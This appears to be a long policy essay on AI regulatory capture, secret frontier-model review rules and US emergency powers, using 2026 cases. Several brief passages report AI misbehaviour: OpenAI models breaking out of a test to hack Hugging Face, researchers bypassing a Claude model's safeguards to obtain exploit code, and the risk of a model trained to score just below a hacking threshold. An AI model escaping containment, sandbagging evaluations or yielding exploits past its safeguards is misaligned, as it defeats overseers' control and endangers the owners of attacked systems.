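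Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. When capture is weak, the public gets less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. When it is strong, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. They call it "corrosive capture" when companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, which is the main worry with AI.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt that the evidence is complete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the example that comes closest to meeting it. They accept that they will miss some real capture because they think false accusations are more common, so a case that fails their test may still deserve suspicion.

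Most lobbying is not capture under this standard. A company that asks a minister for a weaker rule is only lobbying, even if its argument is good enough to persuade the minister. A regulator that relies on company engineers to explain a model is not captured as long as it can reject their advice. When a government threatens a company to get its way, the problem is state power rather than capture.

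### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and AI has all three. A developer can test a model for months before anyone outside knows it exists, and then choose which results to publish. University researchers who might check those results often need the industry's computing power to study large models. Companies also hire the officials who understand the rules, and sometimes pay for technical staff in government. They help write standards too, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites research finding that the code grew weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights were optional.

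The best-known study of these channels, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, is from early 2024, when few AI rules were in force. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. Most of the experts were American, and the team approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

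| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige to win deference | 7 |
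| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |

One expert complained that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else and officials feel they are losing the argument. Another said that developers talk about text and images, while policing and surveillance get little attention. A third described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose the AI race with China.

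Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American policy yet. They worried mainly about weak or absent rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The study measured informed opinion, so it cannot show how much any channel changed a law. The list may also have prompted some answers.

Later research has looked more broadly without settling that question. Birhane and colleagues checked 100 news articles against a list of 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them. But the list includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what a product can do, neither of which requires a regulator to yield to a company. The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The study was designed to describe tactics, not to measure the extent of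 capture.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public comments alone are unlikely to be the means of regulatory capture. It examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping officials with technical material. However, the study counted citations rather than changes to rules, and companies with direct access to the White House have little need to write well-referenced comments.

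### Four cases from 2026

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier AI hours before the ceremony. The draft invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for classified tests of hacking ability. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the maximum time the government could have a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners from 90 days to 30.

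The timing is good evidence that industry figures caused the change. It is less clear that the change hurt the public, because nobody has shown that the testers need more than 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found only one other notable difference between the two versions, a larger role for the commerce secretary, and one of its managing directors called the result "practically the same document". Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so companies did not win that point in the redrafting. Trump's own reason for the change was that he did not want to slow America down in its competition with China.

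The order therefore does not meet the full standard, and a single revision is hardly a lasting diversion. But the order does show very unequal access. An executive order requires no public comment period, so people who preferred 90 days had no comparable chance to object.

In Europe the change was larger and went through a legislature. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI in products that already had their own safety laws got an extra year, until August 2028. In July 2025, executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for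 a two-year pause. Birhane and colleagues accuse the European Commission of uncritically adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the Act.

Industry wanted this delay and campaigned for it, but the Commission also had another reason to postpone, since the standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late. Enforcing duties that nobody knew how to meet might have served the public badly. But because of the delay, people turned down by faulty software in 2027 will have less protection than the original law promised them. Showing capture would require evidence that legislators would have kept the original date without the industry's campaign, or that companies caused the standards to be late. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the standards bodies, but one person's suspicion is not enough to establish that they did.

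The Omnibus also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, which suggests that industry did not simply get its way. The European Parliament and the national governments approved the delay. Carpenter and Moss allow that companies can capture legislatures too, but think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to qualify as capture than deregulation by an agency acting alone.

The third case is a bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The companies' outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic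 risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The industry clearly acted in this case, since a company offered lawmakers the text of a law that would govern it. But no policy has changed, so the case is an attempt to influence legislation and fails the second step of the standard. The proposal's merits are debatable. Imminent catastrophe is hard to prove when the evidence is on the company's own computers, yet a requirement to go to court would make it harder for a president to block a critic's model out of spite. The secrecy is easier to criticise, because opponents could not answer a proposal they had not seen, and they quickly forced a concession once it was public.

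The last case is election spending by super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

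The main contest between the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

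In the largest of those bets, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and cryptocurrency committees together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides.

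Spending on this scale shows that the donors intend to influence policy and are acting on that intent, but not that policy has changed. Spending that fails to win an election can still do harm. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may quietly decide not to introduce a bill, and researchers would find it very difficult to count such bills. Money given to candidates in safe seats doesn't change election results, but it may still buy donors access to them afterwards.

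### Why voters can usually repeal a captured rule

Capture mostly makes a rule's flaws harder to see and challenge, because companies control much of the evidence and have easier access to officials than their critics do. Voters may know what the rule is without knowing what a better one would look like. Capture rarely takes away the legal power to change the rule, so once voters find out, an ordinary law can fix it. Congress passed such a law for the airlines in 1978, four decades after the Civil Aeronautics Board began turning new carriers away. The board closed in 1985.

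Some captured decisions are harder to undo. An expert told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had let advertisers target housing adverts by race for years because enforcers did not understand what was happening. Meanwhile, companies built their systems without the old protections, so adding them later meant rebuilding the systems, which made change difficult in practice. Reversal can also come too late when a duty is postponed. A new majority can bring the duty forward, but it cannot protect people from decisions that software has already made about them.

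National rules can also block stricter state ones. Carpenter and Moss recall that two federal banking regulators exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Voters in a state that wanted stricter lending rules could no longer get them for those banks by electing a new state government. A national AI law that overrode state laws in the same way would leave fewer state rules to expose the weaknesses of a captured national rule by comparison.

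### Rivals, voters and companies that ask for rules

Companies sometimes ask for more regulation, which seems to contradict the theory of regulatory capture. The experts in the 2024 study disagreed about why. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they pay little extra while competitors have to catch up. Motives matter less if the rule is good, but a request for regulation is weak evidence of good faith until the details are public. Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive in private than in public.

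There is also little sign that AI companies have mainly sought barriers to competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that many other groups could try to influence an AI regulator, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. These groups might bend the rules to their own advantage, but they would also make it harder for AI companies to dominate the regulator.

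Rival developers can also check one another, as the two election networks did in New York, but only where their interests differ. Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree about safety law and still both prefer that test results stay confidential or that fines stay low. On such questions, someone other than the developers would need to represent voters' interests.

Stan reports that voters rejected data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Stigler's theory can explain this defeat for the industry. A data centre is a visible burden on one town, so its residents have a strong reason to organise and can easily find each other, whereas a shorter safety test spreads a small, uncertain risk over everybody.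 The ballot results are therefore a poor guide to whether voters could win an argument about testing.

### What has reduced capture elsewhere

If scattered voters lose because organising costs too much, a government can pay someone to represent them. Stigler's data support the idea that organised opposition works. Veterinarians were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and they won licensing laws later in states with more livestock. Many American states have an office that represents households when electricity companies ask to raise prices. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) found that regulators in states with such offices tended to allow the companies lower returns. States that create these offices may be less friendly to utilities anyway, so the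 offices may not explain the whole difference. A similar office for AI would also need access to confidential test results, because without them it would know too little about the models to argue effectively.

Limits on moving between regulator and industry have a more mixed record. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, which is the kind of problem these limits are meant to address. But *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with such limits had less expertise and served shorter terms. The loss of expertise could be severe in AI regulation, because few specialists would take a government job that barred them from the industry for years afterwards. A short ban on working for companies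 whose models the official had personally judged would probably harm recruitment less than an industry-wide ban.

Hiring in-house experts is the most direct way to reduce government's dependence on companies, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other safeguards. Carpenter and Moss's volume covers agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation and finds capture far from complete in each. The Food and Drug Administration employs its own scientists to check drug companies' data, which presumably helps, but it also has strong legal powers and receives close public attention. It also matters who pays the experts. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical staff sometimes make Congress less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Advice against such regulation may be good, but if the industry funds the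 posts, as it already does for some, legislators have no easy way to tell whether the advice simply reflects the industry's preference.

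## Secrecy: classified tests and unpublished rules

A public advocate who challenges an AI company's advice needs evidence about the company's models, and the American government now publishes less of it. In June 2026 the White House, citing national security, told the federal testing centre to stop releasing its evaluations of advanced models (Mahasenan, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, 2026). Two months later the White House finished rules for reviewing new models and declined to publish them too. The justifications for keeping tests and rules secret differ, and voters lose more when the rules are secret.

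### Four kinds of secrecy

Governments classify facts that would help an enemy, such as a submarine's position or an informant's name. Voters usually don't need these facts. For example, they can argue about whether to buy submarines without knowing where each one is.

Secret law consists of rules that officials apply but the public cannot read. From 2006, the American government collected the phone records of millions of people in bulk under a clause of the Patriot Act about records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The clause was public, but only a few officials, judges and legislators knew that a court sitting in secret had accepted that practically all phone records were relevant. Secret law is harder to defend than secret facts, because it keeps voters from knowing what power their government claims.

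Commercial confidentiality protects information that a company wants to keep from its competitors. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that officials may withhold commercial information if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company's own habits therefore largely determine what the public can learn about its products from the government.

AI systems are also opaque even when nobody is hiding anything, because the engineers who built a model may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. A president can declassify a fact, an agency can publish a rule and a company can waive confidentiality, but only better research can make a model easier to explain.

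### Who controls classified information

In the United States, the power to classify information belongs mainly to the president. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, lets the president, the vice-president and designated officials classify information whose release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. It forbids them to classify information merely to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But officials get into more trouble for releasing a secret than for keeping one too long. The Freedom of the Press Foundation has cited an estimate that the government overclassifies 75 to 90 percent of its documents, though outsiders can hardly check this.

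The official who classified a document can declassify it, and so can that official's superiors. President Trump has said that Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, may declassify "whatever" he wants. An administration with this freedom can release only the tests that support its policy.

People can sue to make the government disclose secrets or to challenge what officials did in secret, but the government can end many of these lawsuits with the state secrets privilege. The head of a department formally tells the judge that disclosing certain evidence would endanger national security. If the judge finds a reasonable danger, neither side may use the evidence, no matter how much they need it. The judge then dismisses the case if the plaintiff cannot prove it without the evidence, if the defendant cannot defend itself properly without the evidence, or if the whole subject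 of the case is secret.

The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), concerned a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment. In 2005, a federal appeals court still declined to reopen the case, partly because an enemy might have learned something from the report about how the bomber worked.

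Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see classified information, but their staff do, and the executive largely decides what to show members. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in the chamber. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A member's colleagues can still punish or even expel her for breaking the chamber's rules, and she has much weaker protection if she tells a newspaper instead.

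### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) starts from the paradox that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes but generally the least open to the public. She calls the secrecy around these decisions one black box, and an AI system whose reasoning people cannot follow another. When an agency uses such a system in secret, the second box sits inside the first.

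Suppose a border agency uses a secret model to choose which travellers to question. The inner box hides the model's reasoning, so an officer who sees that a man has a high score cannot tell whether the score reflects his travel history or his surname. The outer box is the secrecy that keeps the man, reporters and most legislators from knowing that the model exists.

An agency's secrecy and a model's opacity each block the usual way of scrutinizing the other. Outside researchers often find faults in an opaque model by running thousands of cases through it, but they cannot do this with a model they have never heard of. When an agency works in secret, the public relies on inspectors, government lawyers and a few legislators to ask officials for their reasons. If the officials relied on an opaque model, they may have no reasons to give beyond its score. Patel (2025), reviewing the book for the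 national security site Lawfare, thought it amply demonstrated this thesis.

In a 2023 essay for Lawfare, Deeks proposed that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI much as it regulates covert action. Under the covert-action law, the president must approve an operation in writing and notify congressional committees. A similar law for AI would stop a president from claiming that he never knew about a dangerous system. In earlier work on secrecy, she also looked to actors outside the usual chain of oversight, such as technology companies, state and local officials and foreign allies. These actors often see part of what an agency is doing, and they can refuse to help.

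These remedies would let a few more people learn some of what is secret. They would not make the model easier to explain, so a committee that learned of the border system would still need its own experts to test it. Technology companies are also awkward watchdogs when the secret rules cover their own products.

### Executive Order 14409

The American system for reviewing frontier AI is a simpler case, because people still make the decisions and most of the secrecy comes from the state. It grew out of voluntary agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to give government testers access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots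 toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026. Their agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use what the government knows about real attacks.

On 2 June, after industry pressure had shortened the proposed review period, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order itself is public, and section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up the review.

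Section 3(a) of the order requires a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that crosses a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not set the threshold but leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

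Section 3(b) orders a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let partners such as a bank or power company find and repair weaknesses in their own software before criminals have the same tool.

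Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models, but this does not stop officials from using powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department issued an unpublished export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.

Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. The developer might have a claim under another law, but it would probably have to show that the government had forced it to act, which is difficult for a company that volunteered.

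### Seven unpublished pages

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold were classified but the framework was not. The official said the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Sources told Axios that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

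OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The three companies asked to keep running comparison tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The next day, officials went through the finished framework with a larger group, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

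The public knows about the framework's contents only from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees might have limited access to it. The framework excludes open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

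Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to run the reviews publicly. A coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Small companies worried that customers might prefer a model that the government had reviewed, and makers of open models did not know whether they could submit theirs for review.

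Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarianism, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all of them. Marcus learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

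Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's fuller answer, a letter of 30 October refusing to release any part of 30 records totalling 60 pages. The index to those records lists the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the scheme. The other 46 pages are mostly emails in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. Officials sent the earliest on 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework.

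The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that covers only properly classified information, which is puzzling because its own official had called the framework unclassified in August. Somebody may have classified it later, which the rules allow under stricter conditions, or only some passages may be secret. The government also cited an exemption for internal advice and presidential communications. The Supreme Court decided in 1975 that the protection for internal advice does not cover an agency's "working law", meaning the finished rules it applies. Protect Democracy could argue that a completed framework is working law, and the government could answer that a voluntary scheme is not law. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these questions when it reported on the letter in early November.

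### The five conditions applied

Voters can read the order, so they know that a review exists and roughly who runs it, but they cannot see most of what matters. They do not know which models the review covers, what officials look for, how many models officials have reviewed or who gets early access.

People have few ways to contest a decision under the framework. A developer can decline to take part, and Congress can hold hearings, but a company that officials leave off the list of partners does not know the selection criteria. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. The complaint is one side's case, and it overstates the government's formal power when it says the government decides which models companies may release, but its point about review is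 sound. The lawsuit is another way to contest the framework, though so far it has dealt with access to the rules, not their merits.

The legal rules, by contrast, are easy to change. A later president can revoke the order with a signature, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress could replace the scheme by statute, though it might have to override a veto.

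An expiry date also gives Congress some leverage over a related programme. Under the same order, the government set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability for sharing such information. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it, and an official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. A sunset clause is meant to make legislators review a programme before renewing it, but the government had not published GOLD EAGLE's terms, so most legislators faced a vote on whether to keep it without being able to examine it.

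The scheme can also still be changed, because it is only months old. Changing it could become harder if agencies began to require a review before buying a model, or if insurers and banks came to expect one, because a new president who abolished the reviews would then disrupt contracts across the economy.

The scheme's greatest weakness is delay. Protect Democracy waited twelve weeks before its request was refused in full, even though it was unusually well equipped to press the matter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the national backlog of information requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. Simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so several may pass through review before the public learns how the first one fared. Even if a court later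 orders officials to publish an old list of partners, those partners will already have had their head start.

The framework therefore partly hollows out democratic control. Voters could still abolish it, but they have little information for deciding whether they should.

### What the government needs to hide

The government has a good case for hiding the test items. Publishing a test of hacking skill would show attackers which skills matter and help them measure their own systems. It would also spoil the test, because a developer could train a model on the questions, or train it to score just below the threshold. Secrecy about partners also has some merit, because a list of companies holding an unreleased hacking tool would greatly help anyone who wanted to steal it.

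Defenders can add that nobody has to take part and that the next president can end the arrangement. A secret rule that binds no one is less alarming than a secret criminal law. But Campus Technology points out that the government has many ways to put pressure on developers that refuse, including contracts, research funding and export controls. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic in June may not feel entirely free to say no. A later president can revoke the order, but voters need to know how the scheme is working to decide whether to elect one who will.

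The case for secrecy is also much weaker for the rest of the framework. The government could publish the legal criteria for covering a model, which officials decide, and any means of appeal without giving away test questions. It has already done something similar for software flaws. When American agencies discover a flaw in widely used software, they must choose between telling the manufacturer and keeping the flaw for spying. In 2017, Trump's first administration published the rules for that choice, including the factors officials weigh and the agencies that take part, without revealing the individual flaws.

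An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of reviews. The Justice Department already reports each year how many applications it makes for secret surveillance orders, a subject at least as sensitive. Similar figures for AI would show how many models officials had reviewed and how often they had asked for changes.

Publishing test outcomes is harder to justify, because announcing that a model could break into hospital networks before anyone had repaired them would advertise the danger. Delaying publication by some months would remove much of that risk. There is also evidence that people can discuss AI attacks in detail without causing obvious harm. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page account within about six weeks. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the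 same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. The complaint contrasts these disclosures with the government's silence about its own methods.

Officials may need to keep the names of trusted partners secret, at least while a model is unreleased, but they should publish the eligibility criteria. These could require, for example, that partners run critical infrastructure and meet a certain security standard. Early access to a powerful model is worth money, and if no rule governs who gets it, favouritism would be very hard to detect. Axios could not establish whether even allied governments would qualify.

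### A legislator who cannot explain her objection

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a compromise of this sort: an unclassified answer to their questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Suppose the government gave one of them only the annex. She learns from it that the threshold is too high for any model now on sale to reach, and she thinks the reviews are giving the public false comfort.

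She can tell the officials, who may ignore her. She can propose a bill to lower the threshold, but she cannot tell most of her colleagues why they should vote for it. She can also announce that she objects, without explaining why. Senator Ron Wyden did this in May 2011, when he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government had interpreted the Patriot Act. Few outsiders could tell that he meant the bulk collection of phone records until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme in June 2013. Americans then reacted as Wyden had predicted, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection two years later.

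She could also read the threshold aloud in the chamber, where she could not be prosecuted for it. She would risk expulsion, and the executive might stop briefing her and her colleagues. She might also be wrong about the danger, since a senator who has had an hour's briefing is not obviously a better judge than the NSA of what will help hackers. If each of the 535 members of Congress made that decision alone, no secret would last long.

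If the criteria were public, she could argue for a lower threshold in ordinary words without revealing the test items. Voters could follow most of that argument, and her opponents could answer it. But if she objected to the test items themselves, voters would still have to take her word for it or the government's.

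## Emergency and national security powers

Strictly, an emergency power is one that a government may use only after declaring or finding an exceptional threat. It lets the government act first and answer questions later, whereas secret rules leave Congress time to ask questions, even if the answers are poor. An American president who declares an emergency gains powers that the law otherwise withholds. The government also has standing national security powers, such as control over exports, which need no declaration. An official can use one by sending a company a letter.

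Emergency powers and standing national security powers can both let a government act before voters can respond. A declared emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publicly renews it, but orders under standing powers often have no end date. In 2026 the American government relied on standing powers for its most forceful actions against an AI company.

### How a declared emergency begins and ends

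Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found four emergencies still in force, one dating from the bank panic of 1933. To declare an emergency under the Act, the president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president decides whether there is one.

The declaration creates no powers by itself. The president must name the statutes he intends to use, and he can choose from well over a hundred provisions. One lets him call up reserve troops, and another lets the Pentagon start construction projects that Congress has not approved. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets them freeze property and block transactions to meet an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

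An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal in the 90 days before the anniversary. This sunset clause is very weak because the president can renew the emergency as often as he likes without a vote in Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and every later president has renewed it.

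Congress originally had a stronger check. Under the National Emergencies Act as first passed, simple majorities in the House and Senate could end an emergency, and the president could not veto their decision. The Supreme Court ended this check in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*. The House had voted to deport a man whom an immigration judge had allowed to stay, using a statute that gave either chamber a veto over such decisions. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who can veto it. The same reasoning applied to similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes.

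Since Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has required a joint resolution, which he can veto, and then a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245–182 to end it and the Senate agreed 59–41, with 12 Republican senators in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and only 248 House members voted to override him, short of the 286 needed. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but Joe Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency that May.

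Congress can also give up the limited power that *Chadha* left it. The Act sets deadlines in calendar days to entitle members to a prompt vote on ending an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end an emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs, so the deadline for a vote could not arrive while the rule lasted. The emergency was public and the law still allowed Congress to end it, but the House majority had suspended the easiest way to force members to take a position. The House did not vote to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada until February 2026, after the block had lapsed.

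### The tariff ruling

The courts did limit those tariffs, though slowly. In 2025 Trump used the 1977 Act to tax imports from nearly every country. Learning Resources, an Illinois toy company, was among the businesses that sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency but never mentions tariffs or duties. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Congress would not have handed over that power with such a general word. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that because the Act lets the president block an import completely, it was odd to read it as forbidding even a one-dollar tariff.

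The ruling makes it harder for a president to claim a new power based on a vague verb in a statute. If he declared an emergency over AI and charged developers a fee on every model they sold abroad, he would probably lose in court. But the justices did not ask whether an emergency really existed, and they left intact the president's power to block foreign transactions, which he could still try to use to stop an American company from serving foreign customers. The decision also gives little guidance on statutes with different wording or powers that require no emergency declaration.

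The ruling also came after the government had collected well over $100 billion in tariffs, and it did not settle how importers would get their money back. On the day he lost the case, Trump announced new tariffs under a trade law that does not require a declared emergency.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies put government orders first when national defence requires it, and lets the government demand information from industry. Neither power depends on a declared emergency, although most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

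Biden used the power to demand information in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers training the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests. Trump easily reversed this use of the power by revoking the order when he returned to office.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later threatened to use the Act much more forcefully. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It now wanted them available for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that he might otherwise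 use the Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

He never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether he could. A government lawyer could argue that an order for Claude should be treated like any other order, and that a supplier should not be able to refuse it by attaching conditions. Anthropic could answer that the Act lets the government have its orders filled first but does not let it change what a company sells. If the government's argument won, the executive could use a standing power from 1950 to decide the terms on which the military uses any AI model, without a new vote in Congress.

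### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

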